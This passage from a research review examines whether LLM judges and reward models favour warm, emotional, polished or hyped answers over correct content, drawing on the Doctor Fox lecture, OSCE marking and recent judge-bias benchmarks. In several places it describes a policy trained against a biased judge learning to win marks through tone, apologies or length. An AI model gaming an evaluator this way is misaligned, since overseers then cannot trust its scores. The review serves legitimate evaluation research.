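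A checklist also needs a marker who applies it properly, and Florida's simulated patients were generous even on the most factual checklist items. According to the studies in Chong and colleagues' review, trained markers who are not physicians agree well with physicians on checklists, but misclassify up to 25 per cent of students when deciding who passes. Chong and colleagues suggest that these markers lack the medical knowledge to give credit for some lines of questioning, such as those that rule out an alternative diagnosis. Similarly, a weak AI judge might check simple facts reliably but have little except style to go on when choosing the better of two expert answers.

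### The Doctor Fox lecture

Warm candidates may also be good doctors, so the studies above can't fully separate warmth from competence. Researchers who studied lecturing separated manner from content by deliberately varying them.

In the most famous attempt, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and invented an impressive biography. He lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), he spoke three times to a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, with an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and unrelated references. An article in the statistics magazine *Significance* adds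 that the talk used phrases from a *Scientific American* piece without conveying their meaning. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, says the actor's warm smile made the audience feel he cared.

Nobody noticed that the lecture was nonsense. According to *Significance*, everyone said that Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90 per cent said that he had organised his material well.

The experiment is weak evidence about warmth because it had no comparison lecture, so nobody can tell how much of the approval came from the delivery. The lecturer combined a warm smile with humour, confidence, a title and false credentials, and the audience probably knew too little game theory to catch him out. The researchers wanted to show that people could feel they had learned something from an empty talk. But Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, acknowledged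 that the original study had neither tested what the audience learned nor asked them whether they had learned anything.

Peer and Babad filled part of that gap four decades later in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), showing the original video to several groups of students. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, so the researchers reversed the wording. They also warned some students about this tendency and asked them to avoid it, as Education Week (2014) reported. The students still rated Dr Fox favourably. The effect also persisted when the researchers tested whether the speaker's prestige or the students' ignorance of the subject could explain it. When asked directly, however, the students did not believe that they had learned from him. They had given the lecture good marks because it was entertaining. Similarly, an AI judge may be right to give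 a charming but empty answer full marks for engagement, but it would be a mistake to train on that mark as though it measured the quality of the content.

Ware and Williams ran the experiment that the 1973 study lacked. The same actor recorded six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with anecdotes, unrelated examples and circular discussion filling the gaps. He delivered each of these three scripts once with enthusiasm, humour, friendliness and charisma, and once with little of these. The researchers randomly assigned groups of students to watch one version each. The 207 students in the analysis then rated the lecture on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test. The average results were as follows.

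| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Flat | Rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Expressive | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

With a flat delivery, the fullest lecture earned about 14 rating points more than the emptiest. With an expressive delivery, the gap shrank to about 4 rating points and was no longer statistically significant, although students who saw the fullest expressive lecture got three more test questions right than those who saw the emptiest. The expressive lecture with 4 content points had a slightly higher average rating than the flat one with 26, but not significantly so. An expressive delivery therefore both raised ratings and made them a poorer guide to how much the lecture contained. If AI critics behave in the same way, a study that adds warmth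 only to good answers could miss the largest effect, because in this experiment an expressive delivery raised the rating of the fullest lecture by 9 points and that of the emptiest by nearly 20.

A later experiment by Williams and Ware (1976), which Knight summarises, also varied motivation by telling students either before or after the lecture that they would take a test. When the delivery was highly expressive, ratings again did not reflect the amount of content or what students had learned.

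The students may not simply have been fooled, because at every level of content, those who saw the expressive delivery did better on the test. Students who saw the expressive lecture with 4 points averaged 9.5, the same as those who saw the flat lecture with 26. The emptier lecture can hardly have taught the missing points, so Ware and Williams suggested that an expressive lecturer may make people try harder on the test as well as, or instead of, helping them learn. More recently, in *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements*, Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer reported three controlled experiments, with 1,465 participants in total, in which expressive teaching in online lessons improved both ratings and learning.

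Some of the extra credit that students give an expressive lecturer may therefore be deserved, because holding people's attention is part of a lecturer's job. Warmth in a medical answer may also deserve some credit, since patients are more likely to follow advice from a doctor who shows empathy. But the warm answer about warfarin doesn't deserve that credit, because a patient who follows its advice more readily is in greater danger.

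## AI markers of essays and student consultations

Halo is hard to isolate in clinical examinations partly because each examiner sees only some of the students, and only once. An AI judge can mark every script in a collection several times. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used this to look for the classic faults of human markers in AI essay markers, at a cost of about $460. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance by pre-registering the study, which makes it hard to drop the ones that fail.

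Essays have no equivalent of a doctor's warmth toward a patient, so the study can't show whether AI markers favor warmth. It can show whether a judge's marks for separate qualities rise and fall together, which is how a preference for warmth would affect the marks for content.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The judges were six versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of Amazon's Nova models, two of Meta's Llama models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They marked 977 Portuguese essays by students practising for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked each essay independently. ENEM essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies.

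Each judge marked every essay three times, except one Claude model, which became unavailable before it could mark the English essays. Including extra checks, the study made 110,571 calls to the models. The judges had to reply with only scores, so the results may not apply to judges that write out their reasons first.

To separate halo from real links between skills, such as arguing well and spelling well, Sunkavalli used a Rasch model, which treats each mark as the outcome of several separate influences:

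$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds of a judge giving mark k instead of the mark just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, λ a small adjustment for each repeat marking, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching mark k. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for both grammar and argument, but the judge gives 160 for both. If a judge's marks for different competencies regularly miss the predictions in the same direction, a general impression is probably influencing all of them. Sunkavalli measures this halo effect as the average correlation between the misses across competencies.

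### Two comparisons with human markers

The Portuguese collection has only one set of human marks per essay and no record of who gave them. For the registered comparison, Sunkavalli therefore compared the judges' halo on the Portuguese essays with that of trained human markers on two sets of English essays, which had separate marks for different traits. The judges' halo averaged 0.264 and the human markers' 0.148. The gap exceeded the registered margin of 0.10 by only 0.016, and the human average came from two very different results, near zero for one set and 0.26 for the other.

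The two groups had also marked different essays, in different languages, with different marking schemes. After an independent reviewer objected, Sunkavalli had eleven judges mark the same English essays that the people had marked, on the same traits, and analysed all the marks together.

| Comparison | AI judges' halo | Human markers' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
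| Both on the first English set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on the second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo on either set than the more halo-prone of the two people. That removes the evidence for an unusually large halo in AI markers, but I don't think it shows that they have less halo than people. The human halo figures rose sharply when the AI judges were added to the analysis, although the human marks had not changed. A likely reason is that the eleven judges outweigh the two people in the model's estimate of how good an essay is. If a person thinks an essay is better than the judges do, all of that person's marks for it are higher than the model predicts, so a difference of opinion looks like halo.

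Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, and acknowledges ordering the second comparison only after the first had gone against the judges.

### Harsh judges and lenient ones

The judges differed most in severity. On the Portuguese essays, which were marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3-70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variation in total marks, second only to differences between the essays themselves. Every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would miss the differences in severity.

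On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient of the eleven AI judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the mark range, depending on the essay set. The two trained human markers differed by about 1 per cent. Eleven markers will spread further than two, but the standard deviation of the AI judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times that of the human markers.

A constant difference in severity between judges would not change how answers rank, but the judges' severity was not always constant. On two of the four English sets, all eleven judges became harsher as the essays got better, while on another set the pattern mostly reversed. When a judge scores good and bad answers closer together, quality earns less reward and any fixed bonus for tone counts for more. Changing judges partway through training is also risky, because a developer could mistake a harsher judge's lower scores for a decline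 in the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

Marking an essay repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because the judges were already consistent with themselves after one or two markings. Yet on three of the four English sets, even the most accurate judge had a larger error than one trained person measured against the other. This fits Lambert's description of AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias.

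### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

A judge can apply a whole rubric to an answer in one reply, or assess each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly uses separate calls, following earlier researchers who recommended them as a protection against the halo effect.

A language model writes its reply in order, and what it has already written can influence what comes next. If it has just given full marks for a sympathetic opening, those marks can influence its verdict on drug safety. When each verdict is made in a separate call, the model's input doesn't include the other verdicts.

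Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call on 125 of the Portuguese essays. This cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli did not register the test in advance, but the effect is large. Some halo remained, as one would expect, because the judge still reads the whole essay in every call.

Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily make marks more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods on 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human marks. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, essays by language learners and everyday dialogue. Three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each marked nine groups of texts, giving 27 comparisons. The two methods were within five percentage points of each other in accuracy in 16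 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive.

The remaining four results were two gains and two losses. Reading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy on the learners' essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions from the public, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on replies from AI assistants. Only the two gains remained statistically significant after the researchers' main correction for multiple comparisons. Part of those gains may reflect milder marking, since both judges had marked the essays too harshly and were less harsh when they read the whole rubric at once.

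These results show that separate calls do not reliably make a judge more accurate, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo. Accuracy is also an awkward test for halo, because it means agreement with human marks, and people show halo too. In the data on assistants' replies, human marks for correctness and overall helpfulness correlated at 0.94. If some of that link is halo, a judge with the same halo will look more accurate than one without it.

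Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so they seem worth using wherever the individual marks matter. Adding more judges looks less promising, because combining their verdicts can't remove a bias they all share. On all seven groups of texts with graded scales, the judges' marks agreed with each other more than with the human marks, and taking the middle verdict of three never clearly beat the best single judge.

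### Marking medical students' interviews

AI marking of clinical interviews is a closer parallel to the examiners' problem, since it involves both the student's manner and their medical competence. Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten recorded OSCE interviews. Experts had agreed on 174 scores, using a communication scale with 28 items marked from 1 to 5. The models read transcripts and marked each item in a separate prompt.

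Averaged over the interviews, the AI markers matched the experts' scores exactly 27 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and prompt, and came within one point 67 to 87 per cent of the time. The second range is less impressive than it sounds, because a marker who gave everyone a 3 would be within one point whenever the experts gave a 2, 3 or 4.

The models did better on items about concrete behaviour than on items that called for subtle judgement. For example, all four did well at judging whether the student clarified and checked information, but struggled to judge whether the student acknowledged the illness's impact on the patient. Gemini watched the videos for two items that depended on pace and body language, and systematically disagreed with the experts. Its agreement score was −0.47, where 0 means no better than chance. The whole scale concerns communication, so the study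 can't be used to compare how the models mark manner and clinical content.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 92 students each interviewed an AI patient by voice for up to 15 minutes. Each interview received one mark from one of ten teachers and another from the language model DeepSeek-V3. Half of the 100 points were for gathering information, on a checklist of about 40 items, and half were for communication. Agreement between the AI and the teachers was 0.54 for information and 0.29 for communication, where 1 is perfect agreement.

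The AI may not be the only cause of the lower figure. After accounting for the AI's marks and the choice of case, differences between individual teachers explained 52 per cent of the remaining variation in communication marks, compared with 23 per cent for information. The teachers also gave almost everyone high marks for communication, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points out of 50. When a marker hardly distinguishes between students, another marker can't agree closely about who is better. The communication half also included clinical reasoning, so the two halves don't cleanly separate manner from content.

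The published standard deviations also allow a rough check for a halo effect. Because the total mark is the sum of the information and communication marks, the standard deviations imply a correlation between the two of about 0.2 for the AI and 0.1 for the teachers. A strong halo effect would normally produce a much higher correlation in the AI's marks, but so many students scored near the maximum that the effect would be hard to detect.

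In a smaller Japanese study, *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4 and physicians marked 11 students from 1 to 6 in six areas. ChatGPT-4's median marks were higher than the physicians' for two medical skills, clinical reasoning (5 versus 4) and management (6 versus 4), but the same for patient care and communication (5).

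The prompts led ChatGPT-4 to judge reasoning and management from the students' written notes alone, while the physicians could check the notes against a video of the interview. This difference is a simpler explanation for the high clinical marks than a pleasant interview, though a pleasant interview could also have inflated them. Agreement on individual students was poor in every area, and with 11 students none of the estimates is precise.

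Low agreement between an AI marker and experts should be compared with how well the experts agree with each other. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, three clinicians and a ChatGPT examiner marked consultations by an AI doctor. On the criteria for each station, the AI examiner's agreement with a clinician averaged 0.39, slightly higher than the 0.33 average between clinicians. But the AI examiner marked less well when a performance called for stricter marking, which is a serious weakness in a critic meant to catch bad answers.

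### When people learn from an AI critic

An AI critic's comments can help train people, not only models. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, ran a randomised trial with 94 novice counsellors. Everyone had a ten-minute text chat with an AI patient, practised for 20 minutes with a second, and had a final ten-minute chat with a third. During practice, half could also read AI feedback on each message they sent, which covered strengths and weaknesses and suggested an alternative. Separate AI classifiers measured how the share of messages showing each skill changed between the first chat and the last.

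| Change in share of messages, in percentage points | Practice only | Practice and feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 |
| Strong reflections (restating what the patient has expressed) | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Empathy was the only skill on which the two groups differed significantly, by 0.72 standard deviations. Most of that gap came from a decline in the group without feedback, and the rise in the feedback group was not significant. Reflections and questions improved significantly in the feedback group, but not significantly more than in the other group. Inappropriate suggestions fell about equally in both groups.

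Louie and colleagues think the patients' reactions explain the pattern. The AI patients were sceptical of advice, so both groups learned to give less of it. The patients responded no differently to empathetic messages than to others, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to keep showing empathy. Meanwhile, those counsellors became more confident in their listening and questioning skills.

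Empathy is part of a counsellor's job, and the classifiers counted exploring a patient's feelings as empathy as well as expressing warmth, so the results don't show that AI feedback improves manner but not competence. The measurement is also a problem, because the researchers trained both the feedback model and the classifiers on the same collection of annotated conversations. The counsellors may partly have learned the phrasing labelled as empathetic in that collection. Those who saw more examples of strong empathy in the suggested replies did go on to show more of it. The trial had no group without AI practice, and it didn't test whether real patients would have felt better understood.

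Feedback that covers clinical decisions can improve those too. Dai, Gong and Ma (2026), in *Effects of ChatGPT-generated immediate feedback integrated into VR-based OSCEs*, had 65 nursing students complete two virtual-reality stations, one with ChatGPT's comments and one without, in random order. The comments covered reasoning, safety and missed decisions as well as empathy and clarity. Human examiners who didn't know which condition they were marking gave communication scores 3.4 points higher when students had the comments, on a scale from 10 to 50 (0.63 standard deviations). The share of correct clinical decisions rose by 3.9 percentage points (0.49 standard deviations). But the students received the comments during the task, so the scores measure how well they performed with help, not what they could later do alone.

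## LLM judges shown the same answer in a different tone

The studies of essay and interview marking compared AI markers with people, so they can't show whether a warmer or colder tone would have changed an answer's mark. A more direct test is to change the answer's tone, keep its content the same and have the judge mark it again.

### Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful answers

*Justice or Prejudice?* reports such a test on 500 maths and science questions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one, and six LLM judges chose between them. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote one of the two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the judges chose again. The table shows how often their choice changed, averaged over the six judges, with the range in brackets.

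| Emotion added | To the better answer | To the weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 28% (20–39) | 8% (2–13) |
| Sad | 64% (34–74) | 6% (2–9) |
| Angry | 64% (36–76) | 5% (1–8) |
| Fearful | 66% (36–76) | 5% (1–8) |

When the researchers repeated the original comparison without changing anything, at most 3 per cent of choices changed, so chance explains little of this.

Adding emotion to the better answer usually made the judges less accurate, and adding it to the weaker answer tended to make them more accurate. The judges mostly switched away from the emotional answer, which is evidence against the simple claim that AI judges reward emotional tone. Cheerfulness, the closest of the four emotions to the pleasant manner that critics supposedly reward, did the least harm, but good answers still lost many of their wins when it was added, and weak answers rarely won because of it. GPT-3.5,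 the oldest judge, was the least sensitive to the three negative emotions. It changed about a third of its choices when they appeared in the better answer, while the other five judges changed between 62 and 76 per cent.

In one example, the question was whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". Both answers correctly said no, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the more formal one. When that answer was rewritten in an angry tone, Claude still described it as more direct and technically precise, but chose the other, slangy answer because the confrontational tone might put some users off. That reason is defensible, but Claude also praised the formal answer's accuracy both times, even though it wrongly placed "laughter" after "litter" instead of before "lever".

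The results may not carry over to sympathy in a medical or personal conversation. A frightened or mournful answer to a sum is odd, and the rewrites could be extreme. In the paper's example, a frustrated answer about which of two decimals is larger includes a lament about the cruelty of reality. A judge that marks this down might still reward a kind word to someone with a bad back. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the effect could come from other changes GPT-4 Turbo made, as happened with the film review full of typos. All six judges are outdated, dating from 2024 or earlier.

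### Emotion added only to the weaker answer

A newer paper, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used stronger judges and looked for the opposite effect. Its benchmark covers 12 biases and was built mostly from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the emotion test, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed emotional language from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. The researchers then counted how often a judge switched to the worse answer in pairs it had originally got right. They tested other features in a similar way, and the table shows the percentage of correct choices that each feature overturned.

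| Judge | Emotion | Flattery or agreement | Confident wording | Attractive formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| o4-mini | 8.3 | 14.8 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.4 | 45.4 | 68.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

For the first four judges, which are general-purpose models from 2025, emotion had the smallest effect of the five features. Formatting and length mattered more. *Judging the Judges* also found that four of its five judges strongly preferred text with markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) to plain prose with the same content. Their preference ranged from +0.40 to +0.76 on the scale used for padding, compared with +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators picked the markdown version 57 per cent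 of the time on average, while the four judges picked it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

Prometheus is a small model trained specifically to judge. Emotional tone overturned half of its correct choices, so a developer who used it as a critic could easily end up with a policy that writes gushing answers. For Auto-J and JudgeLM, two other small judges trained for the job, the rates were 33 and 24 per cent. The suspicion that critics reward tone over competence therefore looks much more plausible for small specialised judges than for strong general ones.

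The low rates for strong judges could reflect either indifference to emotion or the bias against it found in 2024, because this test detects only a preference for emotion. If a judge is biased against emotional answers, adding emotion to the worse answer makes the right choice easier, and the rate falls. The rates may also be too low. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the original human choice after the rewrite. This was meant to remove pairs in which the rewrite had changed an answer's quality, but it could also remove those in which emotion was most likely to sway an AI judge. The filter discarded 103 of the 500 emotion pairs, enough to hide a moderate effect.

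Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the biases by training a small Qwen judge on many examples in which a superficially appealing answer contained errors. Across all the biases, the share of correct choices overturned fell from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent, while similar training without those examples reduced it to 20.7 per cent. But the retrained judge was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4 per cent) than on the originals (72.1 per cent). A judge that ignored surface features would do about equally well on both. The retrained judge may have learned to mark down superficially appealing answers, which would improve its score on a test where the appealing answer is always worse but cause errors when a good answer is also pleasant.

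### Apologies and friendly endings

The largest effect of wording in this literature comes from safety evaluation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 LLM judges which of two answers was safer, using 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that began by apologising and saying that a chatbot could not respond to the request. The rest of the copy was identical, so an answer that supplied false tweets about chemtrails still supplied them after the apology, and the right verdict was always a tie.

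Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy. Its net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, was highest with GPT-4 Turbo, at 98 per cent, and was 83 per cent with GPT-4o and 46 per cent with Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R Plus almost always correctly rated the two copies as tied, while the smaller Command R preferred the one without the apology by 49 points.

Even a slight preference for the apology would decide every comparison between otherwise identical answers, so the figure of 98 per cent is a poor measure of how strongly the judge favoured it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared answers from two different models, adding the apology to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by less with every other judge. This second test is a better guide to how far an apology would distort a comparison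 between two chatbots.

The first test may be more relevant to training, though, because a policy's answers to the same prompt can be nearly identical in substance.

The judges also probably weren't responding to emotion. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology is a reasonable clue that an answer is safe, and these judges relied on it even when the rest of the answer contradicted it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested a friendly closing line that offered further help, which is closer to plain warmth. It shifted win rates between models by no more than 2 points. When two answers were otherwise identical, the judges' preferences ranged from 17 points against the friendly line to 10 points for it.

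Combining judges into a panel reduced the effect of such phrases but did not remove it, and the judges that agreed best with human annotators were not consistently the most robust. The judges came from the Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation and are now outdated, so the same apology may not affect a current model's judgment.

### Polished errors and clumsy truths

The experiments so far mostly test whether an answer's manner can change the verdict. Others test whether manner counts for more than truth. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the number of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length, then checked and edited the answers by hand. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga, while the answer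 with grammatical mistakes gave sensible advice.

GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared the answers in pairs, and human experts did the same on a smaller sample. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. In a separate round, GPT-4 judged only accuracy.

| Kind of answer | Experts, overall | Claude-1, overall | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only |
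|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1162 | 1320 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1024 | 1182 | 1206 | 993 |
| Correct but half as long | 1029 | 1052 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several major factual errors | 892 | 979 | 861 | 794 |
| Correct with grammatical mistakes | 1108 | 904 | 771 | 1018 |

Both AI judges rated answers with several minor errors above correct answers half as long, while the experts rated the two about the same. Both AI judges also rated answers with major errors above correct answers in poor English, but the experts rated the correct answers much higher.

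The last column shows that GPT-4 could detect many of the mistakes. When it judged accuracy alone, both of its questionable rankings reversed. Its written explanations also show that it sometimes noticed the factual errors in a long answer and still chose that answer over a short correct one. The problem was therefore partly how much weight it gave to accuracy. The prompt also contributed to the preference for length, because it listed level of detail among the things to consider.

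The experiment shows that a judge can identify an answer as wrong and still prefer it, so improving a judge's knowledge may not be enough. However, these judges are more than three years old, so their fact-checking errors are weak evidence about current models. Bad grammar is also different from a lack of warmth.

### What the overall mark follows

Feuer and colleagues studied the same weighting problem by asking judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities, without telling them how much each quality should count. The overall verdict correlated almost perfectly with style and less strongly with correctness. Its correlations with the other three qualities were 0.963 for completeness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

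These figures compare the average marks of whole models, and a good model tends to do well on most qualities, so they don't show how much weight the judges gave to each one. Most of the models also received nearly identical safety marks, so safety, like the key questions in the São Paulo examination, could have explained little of the difference in overall marks.

The deliberately damaged answers are more informative. Compressing one model's answers as far as possible lowered its score by 63 per cent, several times the loss from changing an important fact in each answer. Making the wording repetitive lowered it by only 8 per cent. Together with the heavy penalty for sarcasm, these results suggest that the judge favoured full answers in a conventional, polite style and marked down departures from that style more than errors. Training a policy with such a judge would push it to become thorough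 and inoffensive, but not necessarily warm.

Feuer and colleagues then tested whether the models the judges favoured were also better by more concrete standards. Among eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that don't rely on preferences. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard-Auto scores were more closely correlated with the votes of human users, at 0.81, and those voters also favour positive tone. With only eight models, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be strong.

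For a larger test, the researchers assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with known answers to every question. They tested three models on it before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The scores the LLM judge gave the models rose by 5 to 23 points. World knowledge fell by 1 to 2 points in all three models, safety rose by 0.4 to 5 points, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error.

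The judge's scores therefore rose substantially while knowledge slightly declined. That is a good reason not to use such a judge as the only measure of progress, but it doesn't show that tone was the cause, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on preferences that left tone out. The judges are also outdated, and the main one dates from late 2023.

### Hyped research ideas

More recently, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how scientific ideas are judged when the writing is grand and confident rather than friendly. The study used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite each of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers in 14 ways. Some versions kept the substance but added length, a sweeping vision, certainty or claims of novelty. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail. A few changed both style and substance, for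 example by giving a hollow idea a grand vision, much like a written Doctor Fox lecture.

This benchmark, called SciStyleBench, has three main measures. The first is the style bias index, the average size of the change in marks when only the style changes. The published formula subtracts the mark for a plain version from two other marks, but those terms cancel, leaving

$$\text{SBI} = \operatorname{average}\,\bigl|\,J(\text{styled version}) - J(\text{neutral paraphrase})\,\bigr|$$

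where J is the judge's mark. The second measure is how often the judge gives a higher mark to the version with more substance. The third is how often a strong idea in plain words beats a weak one with persuasive packaging.

Four general-purpose judges had an average index of 0.566. They recognised the stronger version 50 per cent of the time and preferred the plain strong idea to the packaged weak one 55 per cent of the time. Ties count as failures, so a judge that gave every idea the same mark would score zero, and rates near 50 per cent don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing. One judge, the 2024 model Llama 3.1-8B, also lowers the averages, with success rates between 1 and 30 per cent. The other three recognised the stronger version 62 per cent of the time and preferred the plain strong idea 70 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-4B was the best of them, preferring the plain strong idea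 in at least 85 per cent of comparisons, well ahead of the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

The index is weak evidence that judges reward hype. It ignores the direction of each change, so a judge that marked hype down would get the same index as one that marked it up by the same amount. Random variation in marks also raises the index. Clarity was the most affected mark, at 1.185, but it should depend partly on how an idea is written. Human annotators found that the most heavily hyped rewrites preserved the substance in only 87.5 per cent of the pairs they checked, so a few of the changes in marks were deserved.

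Even so, style affected which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, changing the style replaced about 5 per cent of the top five and 16 per cent of the top 30 on average. A research team that used an LLM judge to choose which ideas to fund would therefore sometimes choose an idea because of its writing style.

### Judges that reason first

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before answering, so a judge can check the content before giving a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* by using the same small Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off.

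Reasoning helped the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, on almost everything. It raised the model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 60 to 79 per cent. It also raised the model's consistency from 74 to 83 per cent when the researchers made the worse answer longer, and from 83 to 91 per cent when they swapped the order of the answers. Reasoning used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained almost nothing on difficult chat comparisons or safety, and its accuracy stayed below 50 per cent on both. For safety, a detailed rubric helped the largest model more than reasoning did. Its accuracy was 95 per cent with the rubric and 88 per cent with reasoning.

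Jayarao and colleagues did not test emotional tone. Zhou and colleagues tested it and credit reasoning for the robustness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi K2, which they don't count among the reasoning models, was the least affected by emotion and nearly matched the reasoning models across all the biases. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate what reasoning contributes. Reasoning plausibly makes judges less susceptible to tone, but nobody has shown this as directly as Jayarao and colleagues did for length.

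When Ji and colleagues told their four general-purpose judges to consider the influence of style before marking, the average rate of resisting persuasive packaging rose only from 55 to 57 per cent, and Qwen3.5-4B's rate fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A small helper model trained to describe each idea's style to the judge raised the average to 90 per cent and slightly lowered the style bias index. When an ordinary language model wrote the descriptions instead, the judges resisted the packaging 85 per cent of the time, but the index nearly doubled, to 0.999. Those descriptions made the judges overcorrect, so their marks depended on style more than before.

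## Chatbot Arena votes and models tuned to please

AI critics' preferences come partly from people, because developers train many reward models on human preferences and often check an LLM judge by how well it agrees with human votes. The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two chatbots. A group called LMSYS started it at UC Berkeley in 2023, and it now belongs to a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. In 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. That July, it also began ranking models with reward models built on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*.

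### From votes to a ranking

A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, as Arena's *FAQ* explains.

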